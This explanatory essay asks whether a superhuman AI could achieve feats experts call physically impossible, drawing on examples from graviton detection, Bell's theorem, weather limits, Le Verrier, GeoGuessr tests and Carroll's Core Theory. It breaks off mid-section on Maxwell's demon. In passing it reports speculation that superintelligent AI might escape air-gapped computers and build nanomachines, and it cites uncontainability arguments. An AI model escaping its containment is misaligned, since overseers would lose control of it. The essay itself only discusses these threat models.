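# Could a superhuman AI derive physics that experts call impossible?

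## What it means to call something physically impossible

Physicists call something impossible when they think the laws of nature rule it out, however much money, time or skill people have. Examples include an engine that runs forever without fuel and a signal that travels faster than light. An impossibility verdict is a statement by experts that something cannot exist, happen or be built for this reason. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led people to ask how a superior reasoner, an AI system, real or imagined, that reasons much better than the best human experts, would judge such verdicts.

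The blogger Scott Alexander described the disagreement in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. Some writers imagine superintelligent machines that escape from computers with no network connection, or build nanomachines from simple components. Skeptics object that these feats may be physically impossible, and that if they are, being very smart won't help. The first group replies that anything looks impossible to a mind not smart enough to see how to do it, as a helicopter would to a chimpanzee.

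The sober thinkers use "impossible" to mean what nature rules out, while the speculators use it to mean what people believe nature rules out. Both can be right, because nobody can break a true law of nature, but people can be mistaken about which laws are true. The dispute is therefore about how reliable human judgements of impossibility are, which depends heavily on what each judgement is based on.

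### Four kinds of verdict

Some things are called physically impossible because they would break a well-tested law, meaning a general statement about nature that has survived many precise experiments. A machine that gave out more energy than it took in would break the conservation of energy. One that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into work would break the second law of thermodynamics. Engineers kept trying to build such machines, and *Goedel and Physics* says the attempts ended completely only after nineteenth-century physicists had worked out what the laws of thermodynamics imply. A law is not well tested just because it has been accepted for a long time, as Aristotelian physics was when it mistakenly ruled out the vacuum.

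The exact wording of a claim that something is impossible matters. A faster-than-light signal, meaning anything an experimenter could detect and use to send a message, would show special relativity to be false. But the physicists Del Santo and Gisin (2026) point out in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that hidden influences could in principle travel faster than light without contradicting any test of relativity, provided that nobody could ever detect them.

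Other verdicts come from no-go theorems, which prove that something in physics can't be done if certain stated assumptions hold. John Bell proved the best-known one in 1964. Many physicists had hoped to explain the correlations between distant quantum particles by assuming that each particle carries hidden properties from their common source, and that nothing done to one affects the other. Bell showed that no such explanation can work if experimenters choose their measurements freely. The simplest version of the theorem adds the correlations for three pairs of measurement settings and subtracts the correlation for a fourth. If the particles carried such hidden properties, the total could not exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts totals up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have agreed with it.

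To escape a no-go theorem, physicists look for a loophole, a case the theorem does not cover because one of its assumptions fails there. Experimenters have closed all the major experimental loopholes in tests of Bell's theorem. The assumption of free choice remains. Del Santo and Gisin explain that theorists can weaken this assumption almost to nothing but cannot drop it.

Experts sometimes also call something impossible when theory allows it but no known method works. Until recently, most physicists thought this about detecting a single graviton, the particle that would carry gravity if gravity, like light, comes in discrete packets. Steven Weinberg calculated that an atom would emit a graviton about once in 10⁴⁰ seconds, some 10²² times the age of the universe. An atom might instead absorb a graviton from a passing gravitational wave, but the physicist Igor Pikovski recalls in Physics Today's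 *Demystifying graviton detection* (2026) that this method seemed to need a detector the size of Jupiter in orbit around a neutron star. Freeman Dyson found that an instrument like LIGO, the American observatory that records gravitational waves, would collapse into a black hole if it were sensitive enough to detect a single graviton.

Pikovski's own group then proposed a solution. *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing* (Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the atom with a metal bar, cooled until it vibrates as little as quantum mechanics allows, and using a strong gravitational wave to stimulate the absorption. For a long, steady wave, the bar absorbs single packets of energy at the rate v²Mh²/(4π³ħ), where v is the speed of sound in the metal, M the mass of the bar, h the strength of the wave and ħ the reduced Planck constant. An aluminium bar of 1,800 kilograms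 in a wave of strength 5 × 10⁻²² would absorb about one graviton a second. Waves from colliding stars pass more quickly, so the group calculated those cases separately. For a wave like the one LIGO recorded from two merging neutron stars in 2017, a beryllium bar of roughly 15 kilograms, cooled to a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, would have at best a 37 percent chance of registering exactly one packet. LIGO's record of the same wave would then confirm where the energy came from.

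None of this challenges a known physical law. In the Nautilus interview *We Will Find a Graviton Before We Find Dark Matter* (2026), Pikovski called the old verdict that gravitons can't be detected an oversight. He is building a prototype and thinks a working detector might be ready in a decade or two. Nobody has detected a graviton yet, so only the argument for the verdict has been overturned so far.

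The remaining claims of impossibility are limits on what anyone can compute or predict. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves such a limit for idealised materials, modelled as infinite lattices of quantum particles. No algorithm can decide from the description of every such material whether a gap separates its lowest possible energy from the energies above. A superhuman AI running on a computer is subject to the same limit, though it might still settle the question for many particular materials.

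The two-week limit on weather forecasts is much less firm. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave about two weeks before they made a forecast useless. Edward Lorenz's work on the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances into large ones, gave the figure more authority. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using a machine-learning weather model called GraphCast. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each one tracked the weather that followed. This reduced errors at ten days by 86 percent, and in a smaller set run at higher numerical precision, forecasts kept some skill to day 33.

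The method needs the later weather as an input, so it proves that good starting conditions exist but not that a forecaster could find them in time. When Vonich and Hakim fed their adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 percent, so some of the adjustment had evidently made up for GraphCast's own faults. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, because their training data omit the small, fast motions through which errors spread. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the range of useful forecasts shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Because these models lack the mechanism that supposedly sets the limit, their results are weak evidence against it. An older estimate,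 that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, has held up less well, since current models manage with about 40.

### Doubt, credence and the tested regime

In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) argued that nobody can know for certain which claims of impossibility mark real limits. She separated the reasons people doubt that progress is possible (a proof, a practical argument, or long effort without results) from the ways it might really be impossible. The laws of nature might rule it out, they might allow it though no one could ever achieve it in practice, or it might just not be possible yet.

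She argues that the doubts are not enough to tell which of these is the case. A proof concerns mathematical objects, and no experiment can show beyond all question that those objects match the world. "No proof is ever better than its assumptions", she writes, citing a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula on the possible symmetries of particle physics. A loophole in that theorem led to the large field of supersymmetry. Practical arguments have the same weakness because they also start from a theory. She illustrated this with the Jupiter-sized graviton detector, thirteen years before Tobar and colleagues proposed their metal bar. A long lack of progress shows only that nobody has succeeded so far.

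Hossenfelder groups the light-speed limit with the proofs, since it follows mathematically from special relativity. The distinction between well-tested laws and no-go theorems still matters, because experiments support the laws, while a theorem can be flawless and rest on an assumption that no one has ever checked. She also counts the limits of the human brain among the causes of practical failure, since people cannot carry out an experiment that none of them can think of. A superior reasoner would plainly help most with this kind of failure.

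She is right about certainty, but no claim about nature meets that standard. Her argument applies equally to perpetual motion and graviton detection, yet physicists have far better grounds for rejecting perpetual motion. Expressing this difference requires credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A physicist might give a working perpetual-motion machine a credence below one in a billion and the detection of a graviton this century a credence of one half, without being certain about either.

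Strictly, high confidence in a law is justified only within its tested regime, the range of energies, distances and conditions in which experimenters have checked it. For example, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that modern calculations using space-probe data confirm the account of the slow turning of planetary orbits given by Einstein's general relativity, the current theory of gravity, to a few parts in 100,000. This is excellent evidence that the theory holds in the solar system, but it tells us very little about the centre of a black hole.

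### Deriving, proposing and establishing

People who predict what a superior reasoner could do for physics may have any of three tasks in mind. It might derive a consequence of accepted theory, propose a new theory with laws or entities that nobody had considered, or establish a fact about nature. Even a brilliant derivation can leave the facts unsettled, as the career of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier shows.

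In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams used Newton's theory to attribute the deviation to an unseen planet, and on 23 September 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later calculated from Newton's theory that the pull of the other planets should move Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes nearest the Sun, forward by 526.7 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). His calculations matched 21 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848 to within a second once he added another 38 seconds of arc per century, which he could not explain.

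Le Verrier could have removed the excess in Mercury's precession by making Venus a tenth heavier, but then the theory would no longer have accounted for the changing tilt of the Earth's axis. He regarded a change to the law of gravitation as a last resort, and instead proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later named Vulcan, or a swarm of smaller bodies. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen such a planet cross the Sun in March 1859, and Le Verrier travelled unannounced to his village to examine his instruments. The excess was real, but Vulcan did not exist. In 1915 general relativity accounted for the excess without an extra planet, giving a figure of 43 arcseconds per century.

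Le Verrier's derivation for Mercury was sound, but he wrongly concluded from it that the solar system contained an unseen planet, Vulcan. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, note that he had reasoned in much the same way when he predicted Neptune. Astronomers learned which prediction was right by searching with telescopes, which revealed Neptune but not Vulcan.

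Philosophers call the underlying difficulty underdetermination, which is when several theories fit all the available evidence equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains it with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Better arithmetic can produce a complete list of the possibilities, but you have to look in the bag to find out which one is right.

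The predicament is often temporary. In the early 1930s, some physicists, including Niels Bohr, were ready to give up a conservation law to explain a form of radioactivity called beta decay. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law and proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, which physicists detected in experiments at nuclear reactors in 1956. Lahav and Massimi describe a choice that was still open when they wrote. Stars at the edges of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain, which could mean that there is unseen dark matter or that gravity follows a different law. Even a successful graviton experiment would leave some choice. Pikovski concedes in Physics Today that a theory in which gravity has no quanta could still account for the result, but only by abandoning the conservation of energy.

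### Three views of a superior reasoner

Some hold that a superior reasoner would not be limited by what experts call impossible, because those judgments reflect the limits of human ingenuity at least as much as the limits of nature. Others expect the well-tested laws to remain valid, and think a superior reasoner would confirm the judgments that rest on them and explain better than people can why those judgments are correct. A third view is that reasoning alone cannot settle the matter either way, because the existing evidence fits more than one theory and choosing between them requires a new observation.

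The three camps disagree about how often a verdict of impossibility rests on a human oversight like the one Pikovski describes, whether any undiscovered physics is within reach of machines people could build, and how much unrecognised physics existing observations already contain. Le Verrier reported Mercury's 38 seconds in 1859, 56 years before Einstein explained them. Someone who expects the verdicts to be overturned can imagine a superior reasoner at the time going straight from those figures to general relativity, while someone who puts evidence first would expect it to list candidate explanations, including the hypothetical planet Vulcan, and ask for more telescope observations.

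## The view that experts' verdicts would not bind a superior reasoner

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates this view with a chimpanzee who climbs a tree to escape humans. It feels safe there because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The speculators think that people who call a feat impossible may just be "800 IQ points too dumb to figure it out", and that a superior reasoner might do things as unimaginable to humans as a helicopter is to the chimpanzee.

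Alexander also gives the sober thinkers' answer. The step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain, because humans can imagine far more than they can do. People can already tell stories about starships that nobody can build, so a starship built by a much smarter being would not surprise them the way a helicopter would surprise a chimpanzee. On this view, people would not find the feats inconceivable, but a superior reasoner might still do things that no human expert knows how to do.

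### The photograph test

Alexander thought he saw real evidence on the question for the first time when he watched o3, then OpenAI's latest model, play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown o3 a photograph of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some readers suspected that it had read hidden data in the file or remembered where Piper lived.

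To rule this out, Alexander took one picture from Street View and the rest from his own old photographs, which had never been online. He used screenshots to remove any hidden data and flipped each picture left to right. He also used Piper's long prompt, with instructions for the model to list what it could see, compare several candidate regions and try hard to disprove its first guess.

| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
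|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, the Llano Estacado, but a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Kala Pattar, a few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A college dorm room, about 2005 | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example; dated 2000–2007 |
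| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin |
| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi; the Mekong came fourth |
| The house behind the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

One of the misses came from good reasoning. The model ranked the Mekong low because upstream dams now trap silt, which has made the lower river less brown. When Alexander told it the picture was from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

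He concluded that o3 really was that good, and said the experience "slightly calms my nerves". The model seemed to rely on clues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture had too few. But he wondered whether every marvel seems ordinary once it has happened.

That reassurance depends partly on o3's account of its methods, which Alexander found unconvincing for both the beach and the plain. *GeoRC* (2026) compares models' reasoning about locations with that of three champion GeoGuessr players, and even the best model explained its reasoning less well than the champions did.

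Readers' tests, which Alexander collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, gave mixed results. One reader tried ten photographs. The model identified the exact resort in Costa Rica but placed a photograph of central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 kilometres away. It did best on tourist spots, and Piper's beach and Alexander's trail in Nepal were tourist spots too. Another reader, Daniel Kang, argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many tasks of this type, because the answers are easy to check, so its skill is weak evidence of general intelligence. Alexander found this plausible, but noted that older models did almost as well, though they had probably had less of this training.

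Human experts can do much of this too. Sam Patterson, a master-level GeoGuessr player, lost to o3 only narrowly, though Alexander objected that Patterson's pictures were too easy and that Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models on 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. The finalists had a map but only one minute, whereas the models had no map but could take up to 40 steps.

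In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested this claim on 52 unpublished photographs for the investigative group Bellingcat. The best models, which included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

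These results put the best models near the level of the best human players. The ability that Alexander compared to the helicopter partly reflects how much a photograph reveals to any person or machine that has studied enough of them.

### The threshold for calling something magic

A post on the forum LessWrong turns this point into an argument. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous blogger Expertium (2025) agrees that no amount of intelligence can override the fundamental laws of physics. But people call things magic so readily that even other humans can do them. Expertium gives five examples:

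- Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player, placed a photograph of plain blue sky in Indonesia.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after 20 minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows and floors.
- Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone.

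If human brains can do all this, Expertium argues, an AI that outdoes them should be able to do much more.

Commenters on Expertium's post challenged most of the list. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother ran the cartel and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Blindfold play takes little more skill than a strong ordinary player has, and a camera can do what Wiltshire did. The Rainbolt video is a selection of his best moments, and he has attributed one of his blue-sky guesses to luck. Another commenter defended the conclusion on different grounds, saying that a machine that had all these abilities and could run many copies of itself would be far more powerful than any one specialist.

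The examples show that people are bad at judging what is possible in a field they don't know. They are weaker evidence about impossibility verdicts from experts, who can give reasons. No physicist argued that a person could not memorise a skyline, and GeoGuessr players already knew how much a road surface can reveal about a location.

### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) proposed in *Profiles of the Future* that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, "he is very probably wrong". In physics, Clarke added, "elderly" means over thirty. He thought too much knowledge could hinder the imagination.

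Clarke divided the mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, he wrote, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot see what must follow from them, as when scientists dismissed spaceflight after others had published the equations for it. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but the vital ones are still undiscovered. For example, Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, a few decades before astronomers did so with the spectroscope.

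A superior reasoner should be very good at avoiding failures of nerve, because these are failures to draw the right conclusion from known facts. Failures of imagination would be harder to avoid by reasoning if, as Clarke held, nobody can anticipate the breakthroughs that expose them. Some proponents expect a superior reasoner to infer even the missing facts from very little data. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that it might think of general relativity after seeing a few frames of video of a falling apple.

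Clarke also used a helicopter as an example, but he thought Archimedes would have understood how it flew once he got over the workmanship. A nuclear reactor would have baffled Archimedes and any other scientist before the twentieth century. Clarke imagined telling a physicist in 1890 that two lumps of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would have called this nonsense and explained that energy has to come from a source such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and that no such source could supply a millionth of that amount.

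### Laws nobody has discovered

The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* makes a similar point with an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house might have thought of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner would have given them no reason to expect it to work until they learned how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Unlike the chimpanzee, which was not clever enough to foresee the helicopter, people in the tenth century were clever enough but did not know the physics. *Strong uncontainability* asks why we should think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

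AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, applies this reasoning to present-day physics in *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*. The page treats the laws of physics as the only hard limit on a superintelligent AI, but notes that people have revised their understanding of those laws before. Extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity until scientists found conditions in which it failed, and physics still has many open questions. According to the page, an AI that found any discrepancy between our understanding of physics and how it really works might be able to do things we now believe impossible, such as travel or communicate faster than light.

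This is the only version of the case that concerns the laws themselves, and it is worded as a possibility. A discrepancy might have no practical use, or might appear only in conditions that no machine can reach. The theory that explains it might also rule out more than the old one did. Newton's physics set no limit on speed, and Einstein's correction to it ruled out faster-than-light travel. Thermodynamics explains how an air conditioner can cool a house, but it also rules out one that does so without using energy.

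### Going around a law and breaking it

A helicopter obeys the law of gravity and stays up by pushing air downwards. The chimpanzee went wrong because he considered only the ways of reaching him that he knew about, and humans had another. Arrows, ladders, air conditioners and every feat on Expertium's list also work without breaking any law of nature.

Computer chess shows how far a superior player can get without breaking any rules. The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017. The program learned chess in less than a day without studying any human games, then decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. The post's author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. Yet AlphaZero wins with legal moves, so a grandmaster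 who could not predict any of them could still be certain that its bishops would stay on squares of the colour they started on.

Conservation of energy is more like the rule about bishops than like the chimpanzee's belief. Physicists reject perpetual motion because the law rules out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, not because they have looked at many designs and failed to find a good one. A perpetual motion machine could work only if the law were false, and examples of surprising ingenuity are not evidence that it is. Clarke seems to have seen the difference, since he set perpetual motion apart as a "wild-and-woolly dream" and promised only that people would achieve whatever was theoretically possible if they wanted it enough.

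The uranium example is harder to dismiss, because Clarke's physicist appeals to a real law. Conservation of energy still held after the discovery of fission, but the physicist's list of possible energy sources had left out the atomic nucleus. Conservation of mass, which chemists at the time treated as a separate law, did not hold exactly, since the products of fission weigh about a thousandth less than the uranium. Verdicts about particular devices often combine a law with such a list, and a superior reasoner might find the list incomplete. A box that gave out heat for years with no visible fuel would look like perpetual motion to anyone who did not know its energy source.

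### Which verdicts are at risk

The chimpanzee argument most weakens verdicts that rest only on the lack of a known method. The verdict that gravitons could not be detected was of this kind until Igor Pikovski's group found a method on paper. A superior reasoner might find many more such methods.

A no-go theorem with a valid proof can be challenged only through its assumptions. A superior reasoner might notice a loophole in them that physicists had missed, and it could search for one far more thoroughly than they can. If it found one in Bell's theorem, the theorem would still hold, but people might have to stop saying that it rules out some particular explanation.

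Some limits on computation and prediction are firmer than others. The proof about spectral gaps applies to any computer, however clever its program. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos sets a similar limit on prediction, because atomic-scale uncertainties, which no degree of intelligence can remove, eventually grow until they affect large objects. How soon a forecast becomes useless is less certain, and a better method could prove the experts wrong about it.

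The argument is weakest against well-tested laws. To extend it to them, its proponents must rely on the possibility of undiscovered physics. One commenter on Expertium's post did so explicitly, suggesting that even the laws of thermodynamics may be more an artifact of human models than a feature of reality. That is possible, but the same could be said of any law, so it gives no reason to expect one law to fail rather than another.

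Even the entry on *strong uncontainability* accepts that some limits probably hold. Chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Physicists can do it in particle accelerators, which is another case of going around a law. The entry also cites the Fermi paradox as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because if such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why no other civilisation has visited us.

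Many people who hold this view could accept the known laws of physics as fixed and lose little of their case. The feats on Alexander's original list, such as escaping from an isolated computer or building nanomachines, need not break any physical law. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues from what physics permits. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches to match one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

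## The view that the known laws will stand and a superior reasoner would confirm them

People who hold this view can accept nearly all of the arguments that an AI could be more ingenious than any human. Their prediction that such an AI would confirm the well-tested laws only restates their confidence in those laws, so their support for the laws has to come from the physics itself.

### Why a missing force should already have shown up

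The physicist Sean Carroll gives the most detailed version of this view in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He argues that physicists already know all the laws of particles and forces that underlie everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity) with general relativity for gravity that isn't too strong. Carroll still thinks physics is far from finished, because the Core Theory doesn't account for dark matter, and knowing the equations for atoms isn't enough to understand how an economy works.

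The Core Theory is an effective field theory, a theory that describes events below a chosen energy without describing what happens above it. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) illustrates the idea with a ping-pong ball underwater. Anyone who pushes the ball and measures its acceleration will get a mass larger than its real one, because the ball has to move water out of the way. This "effective" mass sums up the water's influence in one number, which is enough to predict how the ball responds to a push without knowing about water molecules. Similarly, understanding a game of billiards doesn't require solving quantum gravity.

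In a field theory, physicists choose a cutoff energy, Λ, and work out what everything above it contributes to events below it. Part of this contribution changes the values of constants that they measure anyway. The rest appears as extra terms in the equations. For a simple field φ, these terms look like (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ and so on, where the c's are numbers without units, normally not far from 1. Because Λ is in the denominator, the terms matter less the further an event's energy is below the cutoff. Undiscovered physics at high energies can therefore be arbitrarily strange and still have almost no effect on ordinary matter.

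Carroll sets the cutoff, Λ, at 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, an energy that colliders have explored thoroughly. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, and a proton in a speeding bullet carries about 0.01. The fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen releases 18 million electronvolts. Carroll generously puts the upper edge of everyday life at 10⁹ electronvolts, a hundredth of the cutoff.

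Carroll uses a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry to address the possibility that physicists have missed particles at low energies. Suppose an unknown particle, X, affects our bodies by bouncing off electrons. The strength of that process fixes the strength of a related one, in which an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, and the two turn into an X and an anti-X. A collider can therefore make any particle that interacts noticeably with ordinary matter.

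Experimenters can detect such a particle indirectly. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) at CERN produced large numbers of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once. An extra kind of low-mass particle would give the Z another way to decay, which would shorten its life and widen the range of energies at which it appears. Physicists express the result as the number of kinds of neutrino. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom in the body.

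The Core Theory has three kinds of neutrino. The number measured at LEP, as Carroll quotes it, is 2.9840 ± 0.0082, slightly below three. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated how often electrons and positrons scatter off each other, a rate the experimenters had used to count collisions. The corrected number is 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which agrees well with three. This rules out another particle that has less than half the mass of the Z and interacts as strongly as a neutrino. A particle that affected a living cell would have to interact far more strongly than that.

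A much heavier particle could be beyond the reach of colliders. But if such particles were common, their total mass would exceed that of dark matter, which astronomers have measured. If each particle had a mass of 10¹² electronvolts, there could be no more than about one in every three litres of space.

### What the force measurements allow

A force could also go undetected in colliders if each particle contributed very little to it but the effects added up, as they do for gravity. For *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (2020), Lee, Adelberger and colleagues looked for such a force by hanging a thin platinum ring, pierced with a pattern of holes, from a fibre and rotating a similar ring beneath it. A gold-coated foil between the two blocked electric forces. As the holes passed one another, gravity twisted the upper ring back and forth, and a new short-range force would have changed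 how quickly the twisting weakened with distance. Newton's law fitted the data at every separation from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres. Any new force as strong as gravity must have a range of less than 38.6 micrometres, which is shorter than the width of most human hairs.

The limits on new forces are tighter at larger distances. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, a review by Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), reports that a new force with a range of a few centimetres can be at most about a ten-thousandth as strong as gravity. Carroll notes that at one micrometre a force a billion times stronger than gravity could still exist, but it would have only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism, so stray electric forces would swamp it.

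*The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) recounts how, in the mid-1980s, Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues proposed a new "fifth force" with about a hundredth the strength of gravity and a range of a few hundred metres. Measurements of gravity in deep Australian mines seemed to support it. Other groups then looked for it with falling objects, tall towers and boreholes, and concluded that there was no credible evidence for such a force.

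Experimenters have also tested relativity's prediction that light and gravitational waves travel at the same speed. In 2017 detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, and 1.74 seconds later a burst of gamma rays arrived from the same part of the sky. *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) uses a distance of at least 85 million light years, which light takes 2.7 × 10¹⁵ seconds to cross. If both signals left at the same time, the gravitational waves travelled faster than the light by at most 7 parts in 10¹⁶. If the gamma rays left ten seconds later and partly caught up, the gravitational waves were slower by at most 3 parts in 10¹⁵. More exotic models of the explosion allow longer delays and would loosen these limits about a hundredfold.

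Some theories of quantum gravity predict that light's speed depends slightly on its energy. The LHAASO Collaboration (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, looked for this effect in the brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded and did not find it. If the change in speed is proportional to the energy, the result implies that light of a trillion electronvolts travels at the same speed as ordinary light to within about one part in 10¹⁷.

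These measurements support the theory that forbids faster-than-light signals, and they tightly limit how wrong that theory could be about light and gravity. None of them directly tests whether some other signal could travel faster than light.

### New theories keep the old results

Physicists have replaced basic theories before and expect to again. But the measurements that supported the old theory remain, so its successor has to give nearly the same numbers under the same conditions. In relativity, a moving clock runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c the speed of light. Newton's theory predicts no slowing, and for an airliner at 250 metres a second the two predictions differ by less than one part in a trillion. Mercury travels through about 540 million seconds of arc in a century, and over that time Einstein's theory changed the calculated position of its perihelion,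 the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, by 43 seconds of arc. Murata and colleagues still describe Newton's law of gravity as valid for most gravitational phenomena in the universe.

A superior reasoner's new theory would still have to account for existing observations. If the theory allowed an ordinary dynamo to give out more energy than it took in, it would also have to explain why engineers have never noticed a surplus from the dynamos in power stations.

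However, a new theory can discard old ideas. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across empty space, while in Einstein's it is a curvature of space and time whose changes travel at the speed of light. A successor to today's physics might be just as unfamiliar, and it might allow things nobody expects outside the conditions tested so far.

This history also gives critics of Carroll their most obvious objection. The blog post *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) asks whether leading thinkers in almost any era, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists who came after Newton, could have said the same. *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, quotes Carroll's reply to this sort of criticism. He said that a century earlier, anyone could have pointed to everyday facts that physics could not explain, such as why the Sun shines and why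 tables are solid. The blogger thinks Carroll is probably right, but answered that in 1880 hardly anyone would have seen that those facts called for new laws.

The example of 1880 shows that a lack of obvious puzzles is poor evidence of a complete theory. Carroll has a better reply in his 2021 paper. Nothing in Newton's theory indicated whether it would fail when gravity was strong or when it was weak, at high speeds, or for objects made of antimatter. An effective field theory specifies the particle collision energies at which it should hold, and physicists have tested the Core Theory well beyond the energies of everyday life. Physicists in 1880 had no comparable way to tell how far they could trust their theories.

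### Maxwell's demon and the price of knowledge

The second law of thermodynamics seems easier to get around than the conservation of energy, because it describes what large numbers of molecules do on average. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could see individual molecules and controlled a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it would make one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work, and an engine could then run on the difference. The being, which came to be called Maxwell's demon, would beat the second law purely by knowing more than we do, so it is a good model of what a superior reasoner might hope to achieve. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) traces what came of the idea.

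Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box, at the same temperature as its surroundings. His engine works in a cycle:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and looks to see which half the molecule is in.
2. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by pushing the partition towards the empty half, lifts the weight.
3. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings as it pushes, until it has the whole box to itself again.
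4. The demon removes the partition and starts again.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As the volume doubles, the gas does kT ln 2 of work, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The amount is tiny, but the engine appears to repeatedly turn heat from a single source entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

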